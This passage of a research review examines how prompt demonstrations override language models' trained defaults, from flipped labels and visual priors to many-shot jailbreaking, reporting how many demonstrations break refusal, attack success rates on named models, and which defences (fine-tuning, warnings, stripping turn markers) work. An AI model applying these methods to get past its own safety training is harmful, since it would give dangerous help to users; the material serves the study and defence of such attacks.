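3. Each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved component adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence d in its favour.
4. The prompt can be as long as necessary.

It follows that some prompt will make the model behave almost exactly like its ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). To bring the model's average score within ε of the component's, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

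(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, as in the exact calculation with a likelihood ratio of 2. The suggested values, based on experiments with Llama models, are 18 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for d. With ε = 0.1, those ranges give between two and seven sentences, even though a log(1/w) of 30 means a weight of about one in ten trillion. Generating several replies and showing the user only the best-behaved one barely helps, because choosing from k replies adds only (log k)/d sentences, which is less than one for a thousand replies if d is 10.

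Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it with a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They then put sentences sampled from this copy in the original model's prompt. Their estimates implied that the original model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which is roughly when it did. An instruction to behave well at the start of the prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In the version of the model without safety training, the estimate of d was a fifth as large. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so each bad sentence has a larger effect.

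The theorem covers prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component. An extension shows that most sufficiently long samples from that component work, provided the evidence does not vary too much between samples. It gives no guarantee for demonstrations written by an experimenter or attacker, because those may look unlike anything the component would produce.

### Whether models update like Bayesians

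*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the first premise with data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and has to predict another. If the model is Bayesian, first generating 20 imaginary flips and adding them to the record won't change its prediction on average, because imaginary flips contain no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

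In the coin test, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the GPT-3 models mostly passed when they generated 25 further flips, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more frequent with 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin shrank as the models saw more flips, and for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference allows. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

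In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they measure how much accuracy is lost as a result. They gave Qwen 2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols and compared their predictions for the next symbol with the ideal Bayesian ones, after mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions. The extra prediction loss was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits, compared with a loss of 1 bit for predicting a fair coin flip. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the observed symbol frequencies, especially when the models had seen only a few symbols.

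Both results can be right, since a model can deviate from exact Bayesian inference and still predict nearly as well. However, neither is direct evidence about trained defaults. A model has no strong prior about a random coin, so near-ideal predictions there don't show that examples would override a trained refusal at the rate Bayes' rule prescribes.

The order effects matter more for the laws of Arora and Bigelow, which depend only on the number of demonstrations, than for Wolf and colleagues' theorem. A language model assigns a probability to every text, including each reordering of the same examples. If that distribution is a mixture of two components, it follows from the rules of probability alone that any prompt reweights them by Bayes' rule. The failed coin tests therefore don't refute the theorem, which depends on its other three premises.

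### Whether the prior is above zero

The theorem assumes that the model puts a fixed weight on a whole way of writing that stays ill-behaved after any prompt. This is a stronger condition than giving every possible token some probability above zero, which language models already do.

Such a weight limits how slowly the model can adapt. Over any run of demonstrated answers, the model's total NLL can exceed the component's total by at most log(1/w). A power law with an exponent of 1 or less eventually breaks this limit. In the earlier example with C = 10, a = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLLs of a hundred successive answers add up to about 186. The total keeps growing without limit, so the model cannot have a fixed weight on a component that gives those answers with certainty. The demonstrated behaviour still prevails, because the NLL of each new answer approaches zero. The premise is therefore sufficient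 for the conclusion but not necessary, and a model that violates it could be just as easy to override.

Training might also remove a behaviour rather than make it rare, and the examples would then have to teach the behaviour instead of recovering it. Wolf and colleagues restrict their claim to training that weakens a behaviour without eliminating it. The heavier fine-tuning in Arora and colleagues' synthetic experiments came somewhat closer to removal, because it lowered the ceiling as well as the prior.

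### Whether the evidence ever runs out

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, since a thousandth demonstration of the same behaviour seems to add little to the first 999. Wolf and colleagues show that their result still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/n^η, as long as η is below 1. The total evidence then still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η), which is the same form as the discount in the crossover formula.

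If the evidence per demonstration declines faster, so that the nth adds 1/n, the total grows only like the logarithm of n, and prior odds of one in a million take about 560,000 demonstrations to overcome. If each demonstration adds half as much as the last, starting from 1, the total never reaches 2, so no prompt, however long, could overcome log prior odds of −6.

Experiments with a limited number of demonstrations can't easily distinguish these cases. Bigelow and colleagues stopped at 128, by which point most of their characters had taken over completely, but that limit leaves little evidence about behaviours that hardly change in that range. A model that still follows its instruction after 50 contrary turns, as Llama 3.3 70B did when asked to repeat a fixed phrase, might stop following it after 60 turns, after 6,000 or never. The evidence might also stop growing because the demonstrations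 suggest an explanation other than a change in the assistant's behaviour, and more of them would then only support that explanation.

### Whether the context is long enough

Even if the evidence never runs out, the prompt does. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to override. Whether it helps in practice depends mainly on how fast the evidence declines. With g = 1 in the crossover formula, the 5,000 short demonstrations that fit into a million-token window would overcome these defaults:

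| α | Total evidence from 5,000 demonstrations | Longest prior odds it can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.7 | about 1 in 5 × 10^30 |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | about 1 in 4,500 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | about 1 in 10 |

If α is 0.5, the length of the context window is not a practical limit. If α is 0.75, a full window of demonstrations is not enough to override the default when the prior odds of the alternative are one in a million. Overriding it takes total evidence of 13.8, or about 36,000 demonstrations, which would fit into a window ten times longer.

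These figures assume that demonstrations deep in a long prompt work as well as the formula predicts, which may be optimistic. Arora and colleagues found that many models' answers got worse near the end of their context windows, which held only 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. They discarded the last 10% of each window before fitting their laws.

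## Overriding meanings and facts learned in pre-training

In a flipped-label test, the demonstrations might be film reviews with every favourable one labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The model then has to label a new review, and the answer that fits the demonstrations is the opposite of the one that fits the labels' ordinary meanings.

Correct labels can't separate these two influences, because a model can reach the right answer in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model infers from the reviews and label words that the task is sentiment analysis, then labels the new review as it learned to in pre-training, however the examples pair reviews with labels. In task learning, it works out the mapping from the pairs. With flipped labels, a model gives the ordinary label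 if it only recognises the task and the reversed label if it learns the mapping.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) shows how much recognition alone can improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Its accuracy rose from 40.6% without demonstrations to 71.6% with eight that were all wrongly labelled. With eight correct demonstrations, it was only slightly higher, at 78.4%. Models can also pick up a set of labels when there is no sensible mapping to learn. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) used five nonsense words as labels, and models with up to 8 billion weights put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those words. A model's use of the demonstrated labels is therefore poor evidence that it has learned what they stand for.

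### Whether small models can flip

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five model families with 16 demonstrations per label, or 32 for a task with two labels. They flipped a growing share of the labels but scored answers against the true ones, so a model that followed fully flipped demonstrations would score well below 50%. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. They concluded that the ability to override a label's ordinary meaning emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger defaults.

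The evidence about size was less clear than this suggests. The accuracy of all the GPT-3 models, including the largest (175 billion weights), fell to the level of guessing but not below it. The researchers classed the largest as a "small" model because it behaved like the others, which makes the claim about size partly circular.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation based on very simple transformers. In one version, the model predicts a number from several input features, and the paper represents a small model by limiting how many independent directions its attention can use. The best small model uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger one also uses directions in which they vary less, so it picks up more noise when some labels are wrong.

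This may explain why larger models react more when some of the labels are wrong, but it doesn't explain what happens when all of them are flipped. The prediction in this version is a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction at any model size. The model has no prior meaning for the labels, so the demonstrations don't have to overcome one.

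*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* disputed the claim about small models, finding above-chance accuracy on flipped labels across models of various sizes, down to 7 billion weights. It tested every number of demonstrations that fitted into the context window and measured probabilities as well as answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a text.

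Krishna Kumar reached the opposite conclusion after testing eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. However, this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset correctly without demonstrations. One flipped demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by between 5 and 10 percentage points, and eight lowered its accuracy on SST-2 to 47.4%. The other 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped label, so the model had just passed the crossover point when the experiment stopped. It passed that point even though the prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which favours the ordinary meaning of the labels.

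Eight demonstrations had much less effect on tasks with three labels. In two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the demonstrations rotated the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Only 27.0% and 23.8% of the answers matched the rotated label, below the one in three expected from guessing, while more than half still matched the true label.

### Whether the plateau was a limit of the models

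*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships* also found that progress on flipped labels levelled off. The models became accurate but stayed less certain than they were with ordinary labels. The study measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across labels. With as many demonstrations as the context window could hold, the entropy gap between flipped and ordinary labels on SST-2 was 0.52 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 0.17 for the 70-billion-weight one. On a task that sorts news articles by topic, the gap was larger in the bigger model, at 1.00 against 0.75. The study concluded that learned label meanings have a lasting effect "that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations".

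That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the prompts had no room for further demonstrations. A curve that looks flat near the end of a short context window may still fall much further. For example, if the NLL of the flipped label follows a power law with C = 2, a = 0.3 and K = 0, it is 0.50 at 100 demonstrations, and ten more lower it by only 0.014, which would be easy to mistake for a plateau. At 1,000 demonstrations it is 0.25.

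Longer context windows allowed researchers to test more examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to hundreds of demonstrations of financial news sentences with rotated sentiment labels, and found that many-shot prompts can overcome the model's preference for the labels' ordinary meanings. This suggests the plateau was not a general limit of in-context learning. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also newer and more capable than Llama 2, so the result doesn't show that Llama 2 would have done the same with a longer window.

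Two studies allow a closer comparison because they tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with different numbers of demonstrations. The model was evenly split after eight demonstrations in Krishna Kumar's study, but it adopted rotated labels in the study by Bigelow and colleagues, which used up to 128. Although the tasks differed, the results suggest that many reports of small models failing to flip came from using too few demonstrations.

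### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Further training can make it harder or easier to get a model to follow flipped labels. Instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* also compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. When every label in the examples was flipped, accuracy fell as low as 31% in PaLM. No Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing, so none had adopted the reversed meanings.

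Flan-PaLM was nevertheless better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Its 8-billion-weight version beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 percentage points and almost matched one nearly eight times larger. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn a mapping, but it increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. Such training doesn't always have this effect. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT family, was also trained to follow instructions, yet it flipped its answers more readily than any other model in the study.

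Flan-PaLM's trained behaviour may be hard to override with demonstrations because its training rarely required it to use them. If a prompt says "classify the sentiment" and the labels are "positive" and "negative", the model can answer correctly without the demonstrations. To prevent this, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 sets of classification tasks, without instructions and with the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. Each training prompt had between 2 and 10 demonstrations per label, and the symbols came from a pool of about 30,000, so the model could only infer a symbol's meaning from the demonstrations.

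They then tested the models on other tasks with flipped labels and four demonstrations per label. This time they scored answers against the flipped labels, so higher accuracy meant that a model followed those labels more often. Accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model, although the training had included no flipped labels. On average, the models now followed flipped labels at least as well as the original PaLM models.

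Symbol tuning restored only a modest ability to follow flipped labels. The instruction-tuned models had started far below the accuracy of random guessing, so average accuracy after symbol tuning was still not significantly above it. The symbol-tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on only some of the tasks. The experiment also used only eight demonstrations, and it doesn't show whether symbol tuning reduces the number needed for a complete flip.

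Symbol tuning may work by weakening the default, by increasing the influence of each demonstration, or both. The second effect clearly plays a part, because the same training also helped with arbitrary labels, which have no established meaning to weaken. When the prompt gave instructions but used arbitrary labels, the 62-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.4%. The smallest model showed a sign of the first effect. Its accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models got slightly better at such tasks.

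### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Symbol tuning prepares a model for flipped labels in general. A developer who knows the desired mapping could instead train the model on it directly. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, published in December 2025, compared three ways of using the same examples: putting them in the prompt, fine-tuning on them one at a time, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained demonstrations. The flipped-label test used Gemma 2 27B and the navigation task described earlier, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. The researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to about 150, repeated each experiment five times and tested on separate questions.

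Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better on the swapped version than prompting alone, especially the kind that included demonstrations. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher because the model was closer to guessing. The models that had demonstrations in their prompts could already solve the puzzle, so they gave the ordinary answer and scored below chance. Telling the models during both training and testing that all the answers were flipped considerably improved both kinds of fine-tuning.

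Part of prompting's failure probably had little to do with the swapped labels. Across 23 tasks with their usual labels, Gemma 2 27B averaged 64.6% with 30 examples available for its prompt and 64.2% with all of them available, usually 150. Over the same range, ordinary fine-tuning improved from 62.6% to 72.6%, and the combined method from 72.3% to 81.8%. Because the prompted model gained so little from extra demonstrations of ordinary tasks, it is a poor test of how many it takes to override a meaning. The result is evidence that changing the weights uses a limited set of examples more efficiently than prompting does. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations cannot flip labels.

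### Facts that contradict a picture

Demonstrations in a flipped-label test give answers that are wrong by ordinary standards, but demonstrations can also help a model answer correctly where its general knowledge would mislead it. For example, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, often answers "2" when shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs the bird has. The model may be unable to count the legs, or its training on birds may override what is in the picture.

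Wang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used demonstrations to distinguish these explanations. The five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, identifying the shape of a traffic sign, telling which way an object faces and describing one object's position relative to another. The researchers used Google's Gemini to edit pictures so that the visible answer contradicted the usual one, and to produce ordinary pictures for comparison. Two people independently checked every picture, which left 510 contradictory pictures and 650 ordinary ones.

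The models saw 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, each a picture with a question and the correct answer. The researchers used ten sets of demonstrations for each number and balanced them across the possible answers, so that a model couldn't improve by favouring a common one. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the contradictory pictures rose by 27.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15.1 in Qwen3-VL 32B. On ordinary pictures, it rose by 2.9 points in the 235B model and fell by 1.6 in the 32B model. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, they should have helped with both kinds of picture. The larger models continued to improve between 16 and 32 demonstrations. In five model families at roughly 30 billion parameters, the gain across both kinds of picture combined ranged from 9.7 to 30.3 points.

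Wang and colleagues also varied what the 16 demonstrations contained. The table gives Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs, again with both kinds of picture combined.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting simple shapes | 43.5% |
| Counting legs, with the question text removed throughout | 38.9% |
| Counting legs, with blank pictures | 28.4% |
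| Naming the colours of simple shapes | 20.2% |

Adding blank pictures lowered accuracy, so extra length alone didn't help. Demonstrations of counting shapes provided about half the benefit of demonstrations of counting legs, even though shapes carry no information about animals. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model to count what was in the picture instead of recalling what the animal usually has. They worked even when the final question included a misleading reminder, such as "dogs typically have four legs". With no demonstrations, the reminder lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. Adding 16 demonstrations raised accuracy by 22.1 points with the reminder and 20.7 points without it.

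Another experiment supports the view that the models' knowledge was interfering with an ability they already had. The researchers identified the parts of Gemma 4 31B's internal representation of each picture that encoded the usual answer, such as those corresponding to "peacock", and blocked the model from using them. This raised its accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8% without any demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations and no blocking, its accuracy reached 73.9%.

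Demonstrations did not help every model, and gains on contradictory pictures sometimes came with losses on ordinary ones. When the task was to name the direction an object faced, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on contradictory pictures by 39.8 points in Qwen3-VL 235B but lowered it by 11.5 points in the version with 8 billion weights. A small Qwen3.5 model fell from 64.2% to 22.3% on direction overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that long prompts may cause such declines, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with pictures can take up more than 100,000 tokens. Direction is also the hardest of the five tests to interpret, because only the contradictory pictures had "up" or "down" as the answer, so the effect of an unusual pose can't be separated from that of a rare label. In colour identification, Qwen3-VL 32B improved from 70.0% to 96.7% on animals with the wrong colour but dropped from 91.7%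 to 87.9% on ordinary ones.

Small models may also have relied little on the demonstrated answers. When the researchers shuffled the answers in 32 demonstrations of simple shapes, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while that of the version with 2 billion weights fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* reported a similar difference between large and small language models.

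Finally, demonstrations did not reliably help when the model lacked the underlying skill. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task where knowledge of animals could not mislead them. Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy for some numbers but lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

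## Overriding refusal and trained character: many-shot jailbreaking

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to speak as a considerate assistant, so these defaults show how well such training withstands demonstrations. Many-shot jailbreaking is the adversarial test. The prompt contains a long transcript in which the assistant complies with requests it would normally refuse, followed by a new request. The number of exchanges needed before the model also complies measures how well its safety training holds.

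### Counts on models from 2023 and 2024

Anil and colleagues tested refusal with requests for help with misuse, such as weapons and disinformation. They tested the assistant's character with yes-or-no questions about malign traits, including psychopathy, narcissism and a belief that the ends justify the means. They also tested it with harmless questions, which the assistant in the demonstrations answered with insults.

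On Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect on any of these behaviours, while 256 consistently overrode the default. Once the prompt was long enough, the model almost always showed the malign traits and insulted the user, but its refusal of misuse requests was less completely overridden. The share of harmful replies to those requests was still rising at the longest prompts tested, nearly 70,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how many demonstrations would override refusal entirely or when adding more would stop having an effect. The exponents were similar for all four categories of misuse (violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods and services), even though the content was very different.

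The comparison between developers used only the questions about malign traits. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models from four companies (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) adopt the demonstrated answers, although Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many it could be given. Because these were one-word answers about character, the result doesn't show that 128 demonstrations would have made GPT-4 give dangerous help.

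A separate part of the team repeated the refusal test with its own code and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. HarmBench's creators had tried other automated attacks on this model, and the best had a 2% success rate. Asking directly never worked. GPT-4 judged the replies, and it agreed with the benchmark's own labels on 91% of about 200,000 examples. The compliance rate varied between types of harm, but Anil and colleagues warn against treating a low rate as evidence of robustness, because the types with the lowest rates also had the fewest demonstrations in the prompts.

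Ackerman and Panickssery report counts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller and slightly newer model. They used three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults. The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate before additional training.

| Test set | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 48 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% |
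| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% (28 demonstrations) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% |

Four demonstrations nearly brought the model to the crossover point for insults but barely affected its refusals. Even with 48, it still refused or otherwise answered acceptably more often than not. Safety training may have made refusal a stronger default than politeness. Insults may also be easier to continue, since the same rudeness fits any question, while each harmful request needs a different answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

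### What training did to the curve

More safety training is the obvious defence. To test it, Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of harmful replies at several stages of training and tracked changes in the power law's intercept and exponent. A defence could work by raising the intercept or lowering the exponent.

They began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general conversations. As training went on, insulting replies became less likely at every number of demonstrations, and so did deceptive ones in the reinforcement learning runs. When negative log-likelihood was plotted against the number of demonstrations on logarithmic axes, the line moved up but stayed as steep as before, so additional demonstrations kept making the behaviour more likely. Arora and colleagues' comparison of the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B likewise suggested that tuning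 had mainly lowered the behaviour's prior probability.

Part of the rise could have been a side effect of reinforcement learning, which can change how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely words. Sharper concentration would raise the NLL of an unlikely reply even if the model's tendency to insult people had not changed. To check, the researchers recalculated the NLLs at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9, with higher temperatures spreading probability more evenly. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the NLL by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

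In the next experiment, the researchers trained a model directly against the attack. They built prompts with one to ten demonstrations, using every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always ended them with a harmless reply for the model to imitate. They fine-tuned the model on up to a billion tokens of these prompts, then tested it with up to 30 demonstrations. Again, harmful replies started out less likely, but harmful demonstrations raised their probability about as quickly as before.

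By contrast, after enough fine-tuning, demonstrations of good behaviour no longer made the same model more likely to give benign replies, and their curve became flat. The model had already learned to give such replies, so the examples added no new information. Harmful examples still added information because they conflicted with what it had learned. A flat curve for good behaviour therefore doesn't show that training has stopped a model from learning bad behaviour from its prompt.

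Reinforcement learning aimed at the attack had the same effect: the intercept rose and the exponent did not change. Anil and colleagues used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts with attack prompts containing up to ten demonstrations. The model sometimes produced harmful replies to these, and the training penalised it when it did. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to the attack made no qualitative difference.

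The intercept may exaggerate how much this training improved safety. Reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of the benign replies the researchers had written in advance, probably because the model now phrased its answers differently. The same change of style could make a particular harmful reply less likely without making the model less willing to write a different one. This doesn't affect the finding about the exponent much.

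### Why a higher intercept delays the override

Under the power law, multiplying the intercept C by k multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by k^(1/a). If the curve is shallow, meaning a is small, a modest increase in C can therefore require many more demonstrations.

| Increase in C | Demonstrations needed if a = 0.5 | If a = 0.25 | If a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
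| 50% | 2.3 times | 5.1 times | 58 times |
| 100% | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |

All of these numbers are finite, which is why Anil and colleagues wrote in their public summary that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Preventing it would require an exponent close to zero, or a floor K so high that the harmful reply stays unlikely after any number of demonstrations. The researchers saw no significant change in K during supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

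Delaying the override can still be enough in practice, because no prompt can be longer than the context window. Suppose a model needs 256 demonstrations and its window has room for 5,000. To make the override need more demonstrations than fit, training must multiply C by 4.4 if a is 0.5, or by 1.35 if a is 0.1. But if the developer later makes the window ten times longer, C must be 14 times its original value if a is 0.5, or 1.7 times if a is 0.1.

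Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might protect a deployed model with a limited context window, but doubt that it is a long-term solution. Other weaknesses in a model can lower the intercept and undo part of the delay. The exponent may also rise in newer generations, as it did in larger models within the Claude 2.0 family, and the table shows that the same increase in C then delays the jailbreak less.

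The delay a developer needs also depends on how rare the failure must be. In the earlier example, the one-word answer became more likely than the default at about 208 demonstrations, but it reached a probability of 1% after only five. Keeping the crossover point outside the context window may be enough to protect against rudeness, but for serious misuse even a 1% chance of failure may be too high.

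### A study that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including long runs of harmful or insulting demonstrations that ended with a proper reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, added to preserve the model's other abilities. With the longest prompts, the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate fell from 44% to 2%, 29% to 1% and 21% to 4% on the three sets of harmful requests, and from 96% to zero on insults.

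The fitted line also became level or rose slightly on the insults and two of the sets of harmful requests, so further demonstrations no longer made the unwanted reply more likely. On the remaining set, the line still fell, but less steeply. Extrapolating from it, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would begin to give harmful answers at around 256 demonstrations, which would take about 32,000 tokens, or four times the context window they worked with.

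Ackerman and Panickssery credit the result to the variety of conversation formats in their training data, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training examples. The number of demonstrations in each training example may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 harmful demonstrations, or up to 65 insulting ones, and tested on no more than 48. Their model was never tested on a longer attack than it had trained on, so its curve might start to fall again on longer attacks. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anil and colleagues saw no clear flattening even for the short prompts that their training had covered.

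Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that longer attacks could behave differently, but think this unlikely because the slope in the earlier study stayed the same into the hundreds of demonstrations. This is weak evidence, because the earlier study's models had not received the training that produced the flat line. They suggest that a developer could fine-tune on longer attacks if the slope returned. The result shows that fine-tuning can change the exponent, at least over a limited range in one small model, but it is unknown whether it would do so over a million-token window.

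They also checked whether the defence harmed ordinary use, which matters because Anil and colleagues had feared that removing the vulnerability would damage in-context learning in general. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a puzzle whose rule it had to infer from up to 64 examples. It refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 against the original's 7.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

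The fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the original in long, harmless conversations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies from both models side by side, it preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. When it judged replies one at a time, it found both models equally appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the preference to the fine-tuned model's style, which had fewer lists and less explanation. They expect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would reduce the effect.

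An attempt to prevent the attack without relying on retraining alone was less successful. It used activation steering, with vectors meant to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. Weak steering had no effect, and strong steering disrupted ordinary in-context learning along with the attack. Anil and colleagues had feared this trade-off, which fine-tuning largely avoided.

### Defences that change the prompt

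A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it, without changing the weights. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences on Claude 2.0 against attacks with 8 to 205 demonstrations. One put 20 examples of the model refusing harmful questions before the attack. The other put a warning before the attack and a short reminder after the final question. The warning said that the question might be a trick, that the model should reflect before answering, and that it was free to refuse.

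| Defence against 205 demonstrations | Share of harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 examples of refusal | 54% |
| Written warning | 2% |

The refusals had roughly the weak effect one would expect if examples simply accumulate as evidence. If each refusal cancelled one demonstration of compliance, 185 demonstrations would remain, and with an exponent of 0.5 this would raise the excess NLL by only about 5%. More refusals might have helped, but the researchers considered it impractical to keep adjusting the defence to the length of the attack. The written warning remained effective at every length they tried without any change to its text.

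The paper's main text describes the test questions as deception requests, but an appendix describes them as 256 requests from all categories of misuse. If there were 256, the seven-point difference made by the refusals amounts to about 18 questions and could partly be chance. The warning's effect is far too large to be chance, since it left about five harmful replies out of 256, compared with 156 without a defence.

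The study did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use. A model told that a question may be a trick, and that it can refuse, could turn down harmless requests or answer them more cautiously. The 2% would be much less impressive if the warning also caused many such refusals. In the public summary, Anil and colleagues say they were still studying how prompt-based defences affected usefulness. These defences classified prompts as well as modifying them, and a developer could use a classifier to add the warning only where an attack seemed likely.

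A company that hosts a model can also remove the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, which makes an invented dialogue look less like a real one. Ackerman and Panickssery found that this alone almost eliminated harmful answers in the original Llama model, even with the longest prompts. It worked less well for insults, which still appeared in 73% of replies when graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54% when graded by GPT-4. They suspect that removing the markers worked partly because the small model had difficulty following a dialogue without them. If so, a more capable model would benefit less.

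The most reliable defence is a short context window, which gave the models of early 2023 some unintended protection. Anil and colleagues reject this option because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A small window can also hold many demonstrations if each is very short, as with the yes-or-no questions used on Llama 2.

### Results on later models

More than a year later, Anthropic's models were still vulnerable. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report released with the models in May 2025, describes a many-shot test drawn from the 2024 study. Opus 4 acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. The Claude 3 family was new when the study was published, so training since then had apparently brought no net improvement on this test. However, stronger refusal training might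 have raised the intercept while greater skill at learning from context raised the exponent, and a single rate wouldn't show these opposing changes.

Models from different developers now differ widely in their resistance to many-shot jailbreaking. With 256 demonstrations, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found average success rates of 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.5% on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, and 0% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the 2024 study, about 128 demonstrations were enough for every model on the personality questions. The two tests measure different behaviours, so they can't establish how much the gap between models has widened, but they do show that 256 demonstrations no longer reliably override refusal in capable models.

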